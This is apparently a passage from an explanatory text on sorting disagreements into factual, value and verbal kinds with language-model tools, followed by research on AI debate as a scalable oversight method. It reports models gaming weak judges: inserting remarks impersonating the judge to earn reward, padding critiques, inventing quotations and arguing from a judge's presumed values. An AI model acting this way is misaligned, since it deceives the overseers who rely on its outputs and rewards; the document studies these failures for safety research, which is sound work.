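Some public opinion researchers similarly claim that people on opposite sides of major political disputes mostly want the same ends and disagree about the means, but interpret the dispute as a clash of values. If so, many political positions are derived values, like support for the death penalty that rests on a belief in deterrence. But shared ends don't prove this, because people can weigh the same ends differently, as the medical researchers Maria and Tom did. A survey that measured only whether people cared about each end would have missed their disagreement.

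### Sorting podcast arguments with language models

Few disputes get eight weeks of anyone's attention. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, tried to find the sources of disagreement in recordings of people who may never have met. Their system, PEEL, uses language models to take arguments apart. They applied it to nearly 500 episodes of the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, which features long interviews with scientists, technology executives and others, many of them about AI. At each main step two models work independently, and a third compares their results and makes the final decision. The steps are:

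1. Summarise what each guest said about the risks and effects of AI.
2. Break each summary into *reasoning chains*. A chain consists of a conclusion and the premises that support it, and the models give each premise one of five types.
3. Add any premises that the guest left unstated but the argument needs.
4. Sort the conclusions by topic, and mark each one as optimistic, pessimistic or neutral.
5. Pair every optimistic conclusion on a topic with every pessimistic one from a different speaker, and ask whether one person could hold both. If so, drop the pair.
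6. In the remaining pairs, find the premises that conflict, and give each conflict a type.
7. Ask whether each conflict would disappear if the speakers settled another one. If it would, mark it as *derivative*, and otherwise as a *root*.

The five types are factual, forecast, causal, evaluative and definitional. The table gives an example of each from the podcast and the kind of disagreement it would usually cause under the definitions above.

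| Type of premise | Example | Usual kind of disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | Building a biological weapon takes practical expertise that a language model can't supply | Factual |
| Forecast | Superintelligence will emerge gradually | Factual |
| Causal | A personal AI assistant will block attempts by other AI systems to manipulate its owner | Factual or inferential |
| Evaluative | Contact with real people is preferable to contact with AI | Value |
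| Definitional | A claim that nobody can test is speculation, not science | Verbal |

One comparison is between Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who thinks people exaggerate the catastrophic risks, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can keep a superintelligent system under control permanently. Both treat human extinction as unacceptable, but the models found seven conflicts between their arguments and marked three as roots. In the first, LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for engineers to add safeguards as they go, while Yampolskiy expects systems to keep modifying themselves in ways that defeat any guarantee. The models judged that four other conflicts followed from this one, including whether better AI is automatically safer, as a better jet engine is. The other two roots were whether well-behaved AI systems could stop rogue ones in time, and whether humanity's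 record of finding countermeasures to new technology means much when there may be no recovering from the first failure.

When Koçak and colleagues ran the comparison for three debates, optimists and pessimists contradicted each other in 82% of the pairs about existential risk, 37% of those about jobs and 26% of those about human relationships. The low figure for relationships makes sense because someone can believe both that AI companions comfort isolated people and that companies will use them to manipulate their users.

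Koçak and colleagues compared each premise type's share of the conflicts with its share of the premises, to see which types caused more than their share of conflict. If 30% of the premises in two chains were causal, they expected 30% of the conflicts to be causal. The table gives the observed percentage of root conflicts for each main type, with the expected percentage in brackets. The evaluative figure for relationships counts all conflicts, not only roots.

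| Type of conflict | Existential risk | Jobs | Relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 19.0 (38.6) | 7.5 (33.8) | 6.9 (34.2) |
| Forecast | 25.7 (10.7) | 47.8 (18.9) | 10.7 (12.1) |
| Causal | 40.1 (28.6) | 37.8 (29.0) | 42.3 (24.0) |
| Evaluative | 11.1 (16.6) | 6.7 (15.8) | 33.4 (25.6) |

The speakers disagreed about existential risk mainly because they had different views of what causes what and of what will happen. The debate about jobs was mostly over forecasts, and the main question was whether AI will create new work as earlier technologies did. Factual conflicts were rarer than expected everywhere, but this may not mean much, because people often state facts that nobody disputes. For example, one of Yampolskiy's factual premises is that perpetual motion machines are impossible, which LeCun is very unlikely to dispute.

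In the debate about relationships, conflicts over values were 7.8 percentage points more common than expected and conflicts over definitions were 3.7 points more common, but neither excess was statistically significant. The abstract of *Why They Disagree* nevertheless says that values and definitions play "a distinctively larger role" there. The 255 pairs in this analysis came from only 36 optimistic and 29 pessimistic conclusions, so a single conclusion could affect dozens of pairs. Koçak and colleagues allowed for this by resampling the conclusions 2,000 times, which gave a 95% confidence interval from −4.8 to +20.6 points for the excess of value conflicts. Even in this debate, causal conflicts were the largest group.

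Their main example of a clash of values about relationships also has a weakness. Eugenia Kuyda says that conversations with AI can measurably reduce loneliness, and the neuroscientist Andrew Huberman says that real human contact is preferable. Koçak and colleagues observe that Huberman doesn't contest Kuyda's measurements, and conclude that the two disagree about whether comfort from a machine is the same good as comfort from a person. But Huberman was speaking in a different episode, not replying to Kuyda, and he might doubt her measurements too if he saw them.

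### Where causal claims belong

Causal conflicts are so common that the overall result depends on how one classifies them. A causal claim, such as "automation widens inequality", describes how the world works, so people who disagree about it have a factual disagreement. If causal conflicts are grouped with conflicts over present facts and forecasts, factual conflicts make up about 85% of the roots in the debate about existential risk, 93% in the debate about jobs and 60% in the debate about relationships.

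However, some of these conflicts are better described as inferential. Suppose two economists accept the same figures on how many jobs earlier machines destroyed and created. One concludes that AI will also create more jobs than it destroys. The other thinks we can learn little from those figures about a technology that can do mental work. They disagree about a cause, but more historical figures wouldn't help them. They need to discuss whether the old cases resemble the new one. The models labelled LeCun and Yampolskiy's conflict over past countermeasures as factual, though it has the same form.

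PEEL has no type for inferential disagreements. Koçak and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't separate disagreements about the world from disagreements about what counts as good grounds for a belief. When a few conflicts of the second sort didn't fit any type, they classified them as evaluative. The models similarly treated the investor Marc Andreessen's premise that extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof as evaluative. This premise is a standard of evidence, and someone who rejects it may have the same moral values as Andreessen. So some conflicts classified as evaluative may be inferential. Some differences in values may also be classified as definitional when speakers argue about what counts as a genuine relationship.

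The root labels raise a similar difficulty. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and the investor Ray Dalio both expect AI to eliminate jobs. The models found two causal roots, one over whether the gains will be widely shared and the other over whether displaced workers will recover without help. They also found two evaluative roots, one of them over whether the change calls for urgent government action. But Altman might well want urgent action if he came to believe that displaced workers wouldn't recover. His opposition would then be a derived value, and the conflict would be derivative rather than a root. PEEL tests whether each conflict depends on an *earlier* one, and, as the calculation with Ruth and Daniel's figures showed, taking the parts of a disagreement in a different order can change the answer.

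### Who checked the labels

People often leave their values unstated because they find them obvious. In the podcast arguments, the models inferred 42.5% of the evaluative premises, 40% of the definitional premises and 32% of the causal ones. The speakers had stated more than 90% of the factual premises and forecasts. So the count of value disagreements depends more on the models' inferences than most of the other counts do.

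The models fill gaps on the assumption that the speaker meant to give a coherent argument, so they add a premise that would complete it. But several premises may do so. Suppose a guest says, "People will spend more and more time with AI companions, and that worries me." The missing premise could be that these companions make people lonelier, which is causal, or that an hour with a friend is worth more than an hour with a machine, which is evaluative. The choice of premise determines how the guest's disagreement with an optimist is classified.

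Koçak and colleagues anticipate the objection that people might disagree about values without mentioning them. They reply that PEEL recovers unstated values and that FRI's long collaboration also traced disagreement about AI risk to differences over causes and forecasts. The first reply is reasonable if the models recover the right values. The second is weaker than it looks because FRI had asked its participants for forecasts.

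The appendix to *Why They Disagree* describes how two doctoral students checked PEEL's output. They learned the five types, extracted arguments by hand from thirty of the summaries, and then reviewed PEEL's extractions from the same thirty. They reported whether they were satisfied and whether the models had invented anything or left out anything important. In the first round, one or both students were only partly satisfied with 11 of 109 chains. After the researchers improved the system, both were fully satisfied with 196 of 200.

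This is good evidence that PEEL reproduces the arguments in its summaries, although both rounds used the same thirty. It doesn't show that the type labels are correct, because nobody asked the students about types directly, though they could have complained about a wrong type when asked whether they were satisfied. The students also didn't check the later steps, where the models decide which premises conflict, what type each conflict has and which conflicts are roots. For those steps, the appendix reports how often the models agreed with each other. When two models found the same conflict, they gave it the same type about 83% to 87% of the time.

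Agreement between models can be a poor guide to agreement between people. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) had a model label posts from a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to change it. The model gave each post one label based on its main claim: *fact* if it was about how the world is, *value* if it was about what is good or bad, and *policy* if it was about what someone should do. It labelled 28% as fact, 45% as value and 27% as policy. A second model then relabelled all the posts, and two of the researchers independently labelled a hundred of them.

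The researchers measured agreement with *Cohen's kappa*, which corrects for the matches that chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 1 when two labellers always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance would predict. The two models had a kappa of 0.751, and the two people only 0.450. Two labellers who each used the three labels in the proportions above would match about 35% of the time by chance, so a kappa of 0.751 would mean they agreed on about 84% of the posts, and a kappa of 0.450 on about 64%. The first model's kappa was 0.454 with one of the people and 0.683 with the other, so it did about as well as a person. But the agreement between the models, taken alone, would make the task look much clearer than the people found it.

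People differ partly because the value and policy labels overlap. The instructions to the model give "the death penalty is morally unacceptable" as an example of a value claim and "marijuana should be legalized" as an example of a policy claim, so a post arguing that the death penalty is wrong and that states should abolish it could receive either label. Causal and predictive claims count as fact, so PEEL's three largest categories would all be labelled fact. The policy label doesn't correspond to any single kind of disagreement, because two people can disagree about legalising marijuana over its effects, the importance of personal freedom, or both.

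Chen and colleagues used the labels to compare how well models predict persuasion on different types of claim. They asked eight models whether a reply would change the poster's mind, and compared the answers with what the posters had reported. The models agreed only slightly with the posters, with kappas from 0.079 to 0.178, and did about equally well on all three types of claim. The type of claim may make no difference, but if people can't agree on which posts are about values, errors in the labels would also tend to hide a difference.

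A label can go wrong for the same reasons as any other annotation, including the ambiguity, plural values and mistakes that *Hidden Consensus* lists. Sorting annotators' disagreements by cause helps only if someone can tell which cause applies. If one annotator labels the death penalty post "value" and another labels it "policy", they may have read the instructions differently, in which case their disagreement is verbal and clearer instructions would fix it. Or one of them may have stopped reading before the last paragraph. The researchers couldn't tell which happened from the labels alone, so they would have to ask the annotators for their reasons.

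### Disagreements that nobody has noticed

Asking people directly fails when they don't know that they disagree. *Illusion of Alignment* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a manager who tells an engineer to learn "Torch" before fixing some software. The engineer agrees. The manager means an old system written in the language Lua, but the engineer spends the week studying its modern successor, PyTorch. An observer would see no sign of the misunderstanding in their conversation.

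Liu and colleagues avoid this problem by having a model read the conversation and write multiple-choice questions, which each participant answers alone. If the manager and the engineer choose different answers to "Which version of Torch will you study?", they have a disagreement, and no model has to decide whether it exists. They tested this with 43 people after 18 real work meetings. A small model they trained for this task found an average of 2.89 disagreements per meeting that participants confirmed were real and had not been voiced. When participants gave different answers to one of its questions, they confirmed that it revealed a real disagreement 94.5% of the time.

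To compare models more systematically, Liu and colleagues wrote artificial conversations with planted disagreements and had another model play the participants. They scored each model on *F1*, which is high only if most of the model's questions expose a planted disagreement and the questions together expose most of the planted disagreements. GPT-5.4 scored 32% when asked to list the hidden disagreements and 49.5% when asked to write questions. Their own model scored 52%. GPT-5.4's score rose to 84% when it also saw the participants' private goals, assumptions and thoughts. The main obstacle was therefore missing information, which will probably limit any model that reads only a transcript, however well it reasons.

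They also sorted the disagreements into six types. The table shows each type's share of the confirmed disagreements in real meetings, and the percentage of each type that two models found in the artificial conversations.

| Type | What the participants differ over | Share in real meetings | Found by the trained model | Found by GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definitional | What a term means | 18.1% | 49.1% | 61.5% |
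| Referential | Which particular thing they are discussing | 2.6% | 37.4% | 35.8% |
| Criterial | What would count as meeting a shared goal | 31.9% | 65.4% | 67.1% |
| Scopal | What a task includes | 16.4% | 56.4% | 61.0% |
| Presuppositional | Background that only one of them takes for granted | 7.8% | 56.9% | 51.7% |
| Procedural | Which methods or tools to use | 20.7% | 58.1% | 58.8% |

Verbal disagreements appear under several of these headings. The disagreement over "torch" is an obvious example, but two people who mean different things by "finish the report" may differ over what the task includes. Presuppositional disagreements are often factual, as when only one person believes the team has already made a decision.

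None of the six types covers value disagreements. The model that wrote the artificial conversations was told to avoid cases where one person merely thinks something is more important than the other does, and to prefer disagreements about what something is or how it works. The scores are therefore very little evidence of how well a model would find Ruth and Daniel's disagreement over privacy and patient safety. Some criterial disagreements, the most common type in real meetings, may still be value disagreements. If two colleagues agree to launch a product when it is "safe enough" but have different limits in mind, they may be using the words differently because they care about different things.

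### Looking for values first

Some researchers try to explain disagreements by starting from people's values. *TruthSplit* (Stieger, Terberger et al., 2026) describes a system that shows how people with different political outlooks might respond to the same argument. It contains profiles of six worldviews, including a libertarian, a communist and a religious-conservative one. Each profile lists core values, principles and definitions of contested words such as "freedom". A language model reasons about the argument from each profile, and the system classifies the differences as value conflicts, differences in definition, differences in priority or "assumption gaps".

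For example, a user might enter the claim that a universal basic income would reduce poverty by giving people a financial safety net. TruthSplit would report that a social democrat approves because the policy serves collective welfare, and that a libertarian objects because taxing people to pay for it violates their property rights. This could help a reader who had never considered the libertarian's reasons. But the system uses the same premises for every worldview and varies mainly the values and definitions, so it is likely to trace disagreements to those. Real libertarians and social democrats may also disagree about how a basic income would affect the amount people work. TruthSplit can record this only as an assumption gap, a category that includes both factual and moral assumptions.

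Stieger and colleagues tested whether people could use the system and understand its output. Fifty-two participants rated their understanding of its analysis of disagreements at 4.07 out of 5. The researchers say they didn't test whether its explanations are correct. The profiles are also uncertain, since three philosophy students rated how important sixteen political dimensions are to each worldview and differed by at least five points on a ten-point scale for 39% of the ratings.

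If differences in values cause most disagreements, people with different values should disagree more often. Van der Meer, Jonker and colleagues (2023) looked for this pattern on Reddit in *Do Differences in Values Influence Disagreements in Online Discussions?*. They collected 11.4 million comments from about 19,000 users and trained a model to detect which of ten basic values, such as security, achievement and self-direction, a comment related to. Each user's profile recorded how often each value came up in their comments. Using pairs of comments on subjects such as Brexit and climate change, which people had already marked as agreeing or disagreeing, they checked whether users who disagreed had less similar profiles.

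They ran a hundred versions of the test, using five forums, four measures of similarity and five minimum amounts of data per user. Most favoured the hypothesis of no link, but six favoured a link. Five of those six were in the forum about Black Lives Matter, where users' profiles varied most. In a second study, 26 people filled in a questionnaire about their values and said whether they agreed with particular posts. Most of those results were inconclusive.

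The study is evidence against the idea that a general description of people's values is enough to predict when they will disagree. It does not show that values hardly matter to online arguments. The profiles record which values a user's comments relate to, but not what the user thinks of them. Someone who often writes that governments sacrifice too much for security could have much the same profile as someone who often writes that they sacrifice too little. The ten values are also very broad, and two people may rank them identically but still disagree about whether abortion is wrong. Van der Meer and colleagues also found that some exchanges in their data, such as a factual answer to a question, contained no apparent reasoning about values.

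### Testing a label on the people who disagree

The best way to check a type label would be to settle part of the disagreement and see what happens. A labeller might call the disagreement with Daniel factual because he kept mentioning the backup. If Daniel accepted the backup log and still refused the update, the labeller would have to reconsider, no matter how many others had chosen the same label.

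Researchers could do something similar with the podcast guests. They could ask LeCun whether he would worry more about extinction if AI began to improve suddenly, and ask Huberman whether he would still object to AI companions if they left people with more human friends. The guests' answers might be mistaken, but they would be better evidence than a premise supplied by a model. Researchers could also have people who don't know the models' labels classify a sample of the conflicts. Without checks like these, anyone who uses the labels to decide how to handle a dispute is relying mainly on the models' agreement with each other.

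FRI's participants have already made checkable predictions about how their forecasts would change if particular events happened by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate a useful crux with a person who puts the risk of catastrophe at 25%, and would lower it to about 6% if a certain event occurred and raise it to about 30% if it didn't. If the event occurs and the person stays at 25%, they were wrong about what their view depended on. If they do move, it is less clear why, because much else will have happened by then. The event may also have changed what the person cares about, as learning about pig farming may have done for Eric.

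## Debate between AI systems

Two AI systems can debate a question before anyone has worked out what kind of dispute it is. Each debater answers the other's last point, and the dispute narrows until the judge can settle what is left. In the holiday example from Irving and colleagues, one debater proposes Alaska and its opponent proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. The Alaska debater objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The Bali debater replies that express passport service takes only two weeks. If the Alaska debater has no answer, it resigns and Bali wins.

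Suppose two AI systems debate whether a user should vacation in Bali or Alaska, and the Alaska debater raises a passport problem as its objection to Bali. Neither debater mentions beaches or jet lag. A complete case for Bali would cover every objection, every reply to each objection and so on, like a tree that branches at each step. A debate follows only one path through that tree, but the path is still good evidence if both debaters are skilled. If jet lag were a stronger objection than the passport, the Alaska debater should have raised it. Similarly, a debater that switches from Alaska to Hawaii halfway through loses because it has admitted that Alaska was the wrong answer. Irving and colleagues compare the judge to an amateur watching two professionals play the board game Go. The amateur can't evaluate the moves but can count the score at the end, and the winner is probably the better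 player.

### What a limited judge can supervise

Counting prime numbers shows how far debate can narrow a disagreement. Suppose Alice, an AI debater, says how many primes there are below 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion), and her opponent, Bob, thinks her total is wrong. The judge can add and can check whether a single number is prime, but has no time to check a trillion of them.

1. Alice says how many primes lie in the lower half of the range and how many in the upper half. The judge checks that the two counts add up to her total.
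2. If the total is wrong, at least one of the two counts must be wrong as well. Bob names it.
3. Alice splits that half in two and gives a count for each part, and Bob again names a wrong one.
4. After 40 rounds, the range contains a single number. Alice says whether it is prime, and the judge checks.

If Alice's total is false, Bob can trace the error to a false claim about one number, as long as he can tell in every round which count is wrong. If her total is right, she can give correct counts in every round, and Bob has no error to expose.

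Irving and colleagues use complexity theory, the study of how much computing different problems need, to describe what a judge could supervise in this way. They replace the judge with a program, H, that runs in *polynomial time*, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question, q. H outputs 1 when it accepts a claim. The same program can supervise harder questions if the debaters make more moves:

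| Moves by the debaters | The answer is yes if | Class of questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | H(q) = 1 | P: H can work out the answer alone |
| One | H(q, x) = 1 for some statement x | NP: H can check an answer that a debater found |
| Two | for some x, H(q, x, y) = 1 whatever the reply y | Σ₂P: H can check an answer once an opponent has attacked it |
| A number that grows polynomially with q | some opening x wins against every line of replies | PSPACE |

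PSPACE contains every yes-or-no question that a computer can answer using a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Irving and colleagues prove that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for which perfect play in a debate gives the right answer. *Debate is efficient with your time*, a 2026 analysis of judges' workload, shows that if a debate of this kind can decide a problem of size n, the judge can decide it by checking a number of points in the transcript proportional to log n. Doubling the size of the problem therefore adds only a fixed number of checks.

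These results depend on strong assumptions, and Irving and colleagues call the comparison with complexity theory only an analogy. The theorem assumes debaters who have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and a judge who is slow but never makes a mistake. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) replaces the unlimited debaters with more realistic ones and represents human judgement as an *oracle*, a black box that answers any question put to it. During training, the debaters predict what the oracle would say, and only the judge's questions go to real people. The oracle's answers count as correct because nothing in the theory could show them to be wrong.

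### Disputes about facts

Debate suits factual disputes best, because they can end in a claim the judge can check. Suppose one debater says last night's backup of the hospital's records finished, and quotes the log line "job complete". Its opponent replies that the line refers to the billing database. The judge can open the log and read the name of the database.

Debate works only if the debaters can't fake the evidence they reveal. Irving and colleagues point out that debating the result of a coin toss is useless if the judge never sees the coin. Forecasts pose a similar problem because the judge can't look up the answer and must weigh the evidence.

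In a first experiment, Irving and colleagues used images of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that could see only six pixels of each image, and it identified 59.4% of the digits when those pixels were random. Then an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the pixels. The honest debater won on 88.9% of the images when the liar had to name a false digit in advance. That fell to 74.4% when the liar could change its answer as the pixels appeared.

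Early experiments with people gave mixed results. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) reports that OpenAI researchers had people debate counterintuitive physics questions, and that one or two rounds of debate didn't significantly help people answer questions about a long text. Later studies found clearer gains when the debaters could quote a text that the judge couldn't read.

Two recent experiments tested people who already held beliefs about the subject. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. Each person judged several claims from a set of 121, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical masks. In a debate, two copies of GPT-4o argued for "true" and "false" over three rounds, citing sources, and the judge could question the debaters. In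 a consultancy, a single copy argued for one answer, which was right about half the time.

Carro and colleagues used their scientific and technical claims in a similar comparison, with Claude Opus 4.5 in the roles of debaters and consultant. They chose participants so that about half began with a false belief about the general topic, such as the belief that supersonic airliners never existed. The table gives the percentage of correct judgements in both experiments.

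| Claims and judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, all judges | 63.2 | 70.1 | 61.4 | 60.0 |
| COVID-19, mainstream views | 64.2 | 71.1 | 63.4 | 55.9 |
| COVID-19, sceptical views | 62.0 | 69.0 | 59.3 | 64.3 |
| Science and technology | 41.3 | 57.6 | 51.3 | 48.8 |

Consultants were persuasive whether or not they were right. In the COVID-19 experiment, a consultant who argued for the truth against a mistaken judge persuaded the judge over 75% of the time. When a judge began with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one, only 49% of the judges kept the right answer. In a debate, an opponent will point out what the consultant left out. Among sceptics, though, debate's final lead over consultancy was 4.7 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance.

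Rahman and colleagues also tried claims about climate change, but only with AI judges. The judges' accuracy fell sharply when a consultant argued for the wrong answer, but was steadier in debates. The climate claims, like the COVID-19 claims, were factual, so nobody had to judge a policy, such as whether governments should have made people wear masks.

The rise in judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% is encouraging but calls for some caution. The debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so it had more room to improve than the consultancy group. After the debate, about 42% of the judges still chose the false statement. The judges' confidence helped somewhat in telling which verdicts to trust. In a larger sample that included judges from another part of the experiment, those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 were right 74% of the time.

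Carro and colleagues then used weaker AI models as judges, and most didn't improve. With no instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2's score rose from 84.8% before the debate to 90.4% after it. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which may be chance, but the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Some of the others scored above 90% before the debate, so they had little room to improve.

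In another version, the experimenters told the models to hold true or false beliefs. Two of the five commercial models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, gained significantly. Claude Sonnet 4 moved further towards its assigned belief. Its accuracy rose from 91% to 93% when that belief was true and fell from 13% to 8% when it was false. This result may reveal little about how the model weighs evidence, since holding on to an assigned belief is also a way of following instructions.

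One possible reason for the mixed results is that the debaters knew little that the judges didn't. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal studied debate as a way of labelling answers for training and found that it helps only when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

### Judges with predictable mistakes

The PSPACE theorem assumes a judge who never makes mistakes. Real judges do make mistakes, and debaters can exploit the predictable ones. Occasional carelessness makes verdicts less reliable, but a debater can't plan to exploit it. If a judge always believes that a log marked "complete" means the hospital can restore the backup, however, a debater that steers disputes towards such logs will win more often, and training will reinforce the habit. Carro and colleagues call this *judge hacking*, and cite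 a theoretical paper by Voudouris and colleagues which shows that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) measured the problem in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* by training a model on rewards from a weaker judge. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, an AI judge supplies the rewards that come from people's comparisons in RLHF. *Reward hacking* means earning high rewards by exploiting the judge's errors. A version of Gemini 2.5 Flash solved competition-style mathematics problems, and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged its solutions. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure accuracy.

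When the model only presented solutions to the judge, its rewards kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. It had learned to insert remarks impersonating the judge, and 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic who argued that the solution was wrong. The judge voted eight times on each solution. If six votes went to the solver, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic received 0.25.

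Accuracy peaked at 72.6% without a critic, 74.7% with one, and 77.3% when the researchers trained the model on the correct answers. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on the correct answers. With a critic, accuracy also stayed near its peak. This is probably the more useful result, because developers who have no answer key can't tell when to stop training.

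The critic was not inherently more honest than the solver. Its instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, but it received more reward for attacking them, and by the end of training it rarely conceded. When its critiques had no length limit, it won almost every debate by writing long ones, which the judge mistook for good ones. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this but made subtle errors harder to explain. When the researchers weakened the judge further, the critic invented quotations from the solver's work. Letting the solver reply offset much of the damage.

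Kenton and colleagues think that training with debate will usually lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the debaters. Jiang and colleagues prefer models that cooperate, partly because they have a similar worry. Kenton and colleagues also found that a critic learned only slowly to convince the judge of the truth, even when they rewarded it for doing so. This casts doubt on the hope that honest debaters have a natural advantage, though the judge in this experiment was fairly weak.

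Another remedy is to use several judges who make different mistakes. If one of three judges trusts every log marked "complete", the other two can outvote that judge, but if all three trust such logs, the jury is no better than a single judge. Voudouris and colleagues argue for diverse juries for this reason, and Carro and colleagues tested the idea. When they combined people's verdicts by majority vote, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. When they gave confident people more weight, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate with each other did not improve accuracy further.

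Discussion made some panels of AI judges less accurate. In panels of three copies of one model, a judge outvoted by the other two gave up a correct answer 25.8% of the time and a wrong answer only 17.7% of the time. When these panels had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of seven judges drawn at random from five different models. Copies of one model are likely to share its blind spots, so adding more of them does not make a jury more diverse.

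### Long arguments with a hidden flaw

Debate can also narrow some inferential disputes to a question a judge can check. The reviewers Priya and Lars, who disagreed about what a passed safety test showed, could let two AI systems argue until the remaining question was how many unsafe models pass the test. But many conclusions rest on several weak pieces of evidence, and a debate follows only one line of argument. Irving and colleagues suggest that a debater could summarise all the evidence, state its confidence in each part, and let the opponent attack any part the debater has overstated. They say this works when the pieces combine by a simple operation such as addition, but aren't sure it works in general.

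A more serious problem arises when an argument is long and nobody can find its mistake. In an *obfuscated argument*, a debater breaks a false claim into many smaller ones so that at least one must be false, but neither debater can tell which. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, gives an example. A dishonest debater says that a huge number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. The debater divides the number's possible factors into a hundred ranges and claims that no range contains a factor.

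A quick test shows the honest opponent that the number isn't prime, so at least one of the hundred claims must be false. But to find a false one, the opponent would have to find a factor, and nobody has published a fast way to do that for numbers this large on an ordinary computer. In the debate about counting primes, Bob had to name a wrong count in every round. This opponent can't name a false claim, so the debate never narrows to a claim the judge could check.

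In this example the judge could run the quick test. An expert who reads a 300-page argument that an AI system is safe may have no such test. She might have good reason to think the conclusion is false and still be unable to say which page is wrong. The judge can't side with her on that basis, because someone opposing a sound argument would also be unable to find a wrong page. A judge who requires critics to locate the flaw will accept obfuscated arguments, while one who doesn't will let critics defeat sound arguments by saying that there must be a flaw somewhere.

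In prover-estimator debate, one debater, the *prover*, breaks the claim into smaller ones. The other, the *estimator*, says how likely each is to be true, so an honest opponent no longer has to identify the false ones. The prover then picks one of the smaller claims and says whether its estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim.

In the example, suppose exactly one of the hundred ranges contains a factor. The estimator can give each "no factor here" claim a probability of 99%. The prover could beat this estimate only if it could locate the factor, which it can't do either. If the prover hides the flaw in the same way one level further down, the estimates will be off by at most 1/q², where q is the number of smaller claims, or 0.01% for q = 100. An honest estimator can therefore do well without finding the flaw.

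Debate needs arguments whose conclusions don't change much when the probability estimates for their steps change slightly. Suppose a conclusion depends on a hundred independent steps all being true. If each step is 99% likely, the conclusion has a 37% chance of being true (0.99¹⁰⁰). If each is 99.9% likely, it has a 90% chance. The debaters might not be able to settle which estimate is right, even though the answer could decide the debate.

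*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) turns this requirement into a rule, so that a debater loses if its argument is too fragile. In the paper's example, both debaters accept that a social science claim is true if most of 99 published papers are correct and support it. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers do both, so if Alice says that 66 do, she must be wrong about at least 17 of them. Bob then has at least a 17/66 chance, or about 26%, of catching her by checking one of the 66 at random, and ten independent tries raise this to about 95%. If Alice says that only 50 papers support the claim, a single error would overturn her conclusion, and Bob can win by pointing that out. He could defeat the argument about the hundred ranges in the same way.

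Under these rules, honesty is the best strategy for every question, whatever the other debater does. Prover-estimator debate guaranteed this only on average, and the honest reply could depend in complicated ways on the dishonest strategy. However, Alice can't defend a conclusion that rests on 50 papers out of 99, even if it is true. Li and colleagues also prove that no set of rules can do substantially better on these problems while treating human judgement as a black box.

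This approach leaves out one kind of inferential disagreement. The debaters must first agree on how the smaller claims combine, which in the example means counting papers. Someone who thinks one large trial outweighs ten small surveys would reject that rule. If the debaters argue about the rule itself, the judge will choose the winner by their own standards of evidence, and people who don't share those standards will have little reason to trust the result.

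### Disputes about words and values

A debate can also fail because the judge and the debaters understand the question differently. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell describe an informal debate on theoretical computer science in which a lay judge chose the lying debater because of a misunderstanding about the question. The honest debater didn't notice the misunderstanding, so didn't correct it. In the next debate, they let a judge ask questions throughout. Debaters can also exploit ambiguity. The critic that Kenton and colleagues trained sometimes won a few of the judge's votes by complaining that a problem didn't specify whether its numbers were real or complex.

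In a dispute about values, the judge may still have a choice to make after settling every question of fact and wording. Suppose that two AI systems debate the hospital update and agree that it has a 2% chance of failing, so they disagree only about how bad a failure would be. With the figures that Ruth and Daniel gave earlier, the update has an expected value of 0.58 for Ruth and −1.02 for Daniel. After reading the same transcript, Ruth should pick the system that argued for installing the update as the winner, and Daniel should pick its opponent.

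Neither debate has failed by the theory's standards. The correct answer is "install" if the oracle represents Ruth's judgement and "wait" if it represents Daniel's. A debate can show what follows from the judge's values but gives no reason to prefer those values to someone else's. A developer who trains debaters with Ruth as the judge will get a system that recommends what Ruth would approve. A jury might solve the problem of the misleading log by outvoting a judge's mistake, but it doesn't solve this problem, because neither judge has made one. Adding two more people who think like Daniel would only change whose values determine the answer.

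Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, studied debates on questions without an answer key. Most were moral dilemmas, such as whether a teacher should ignore a struggling pupil's cheating. They first asked four models each question several times in different words, and kept the 145 questions that the models answered consistently. They then gave each model a description of the judge it would have to persuade, who was likely to hold the opposite view, and let the model choose which side to defend. For example, a model that put duty above revenge might face a judge who favoured vigilante justice.

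The models often switched to the side that the judge seemed likely to favour, and rarely switched when they had no description of the judge. This is unsurprising, since their instructions were to win, but it suggests that debaters will look for the judge's values and argue from them. An opponent could expose such a debater on a factual question by producing the log, but would have no similar evidence on whether revenge is ever right.

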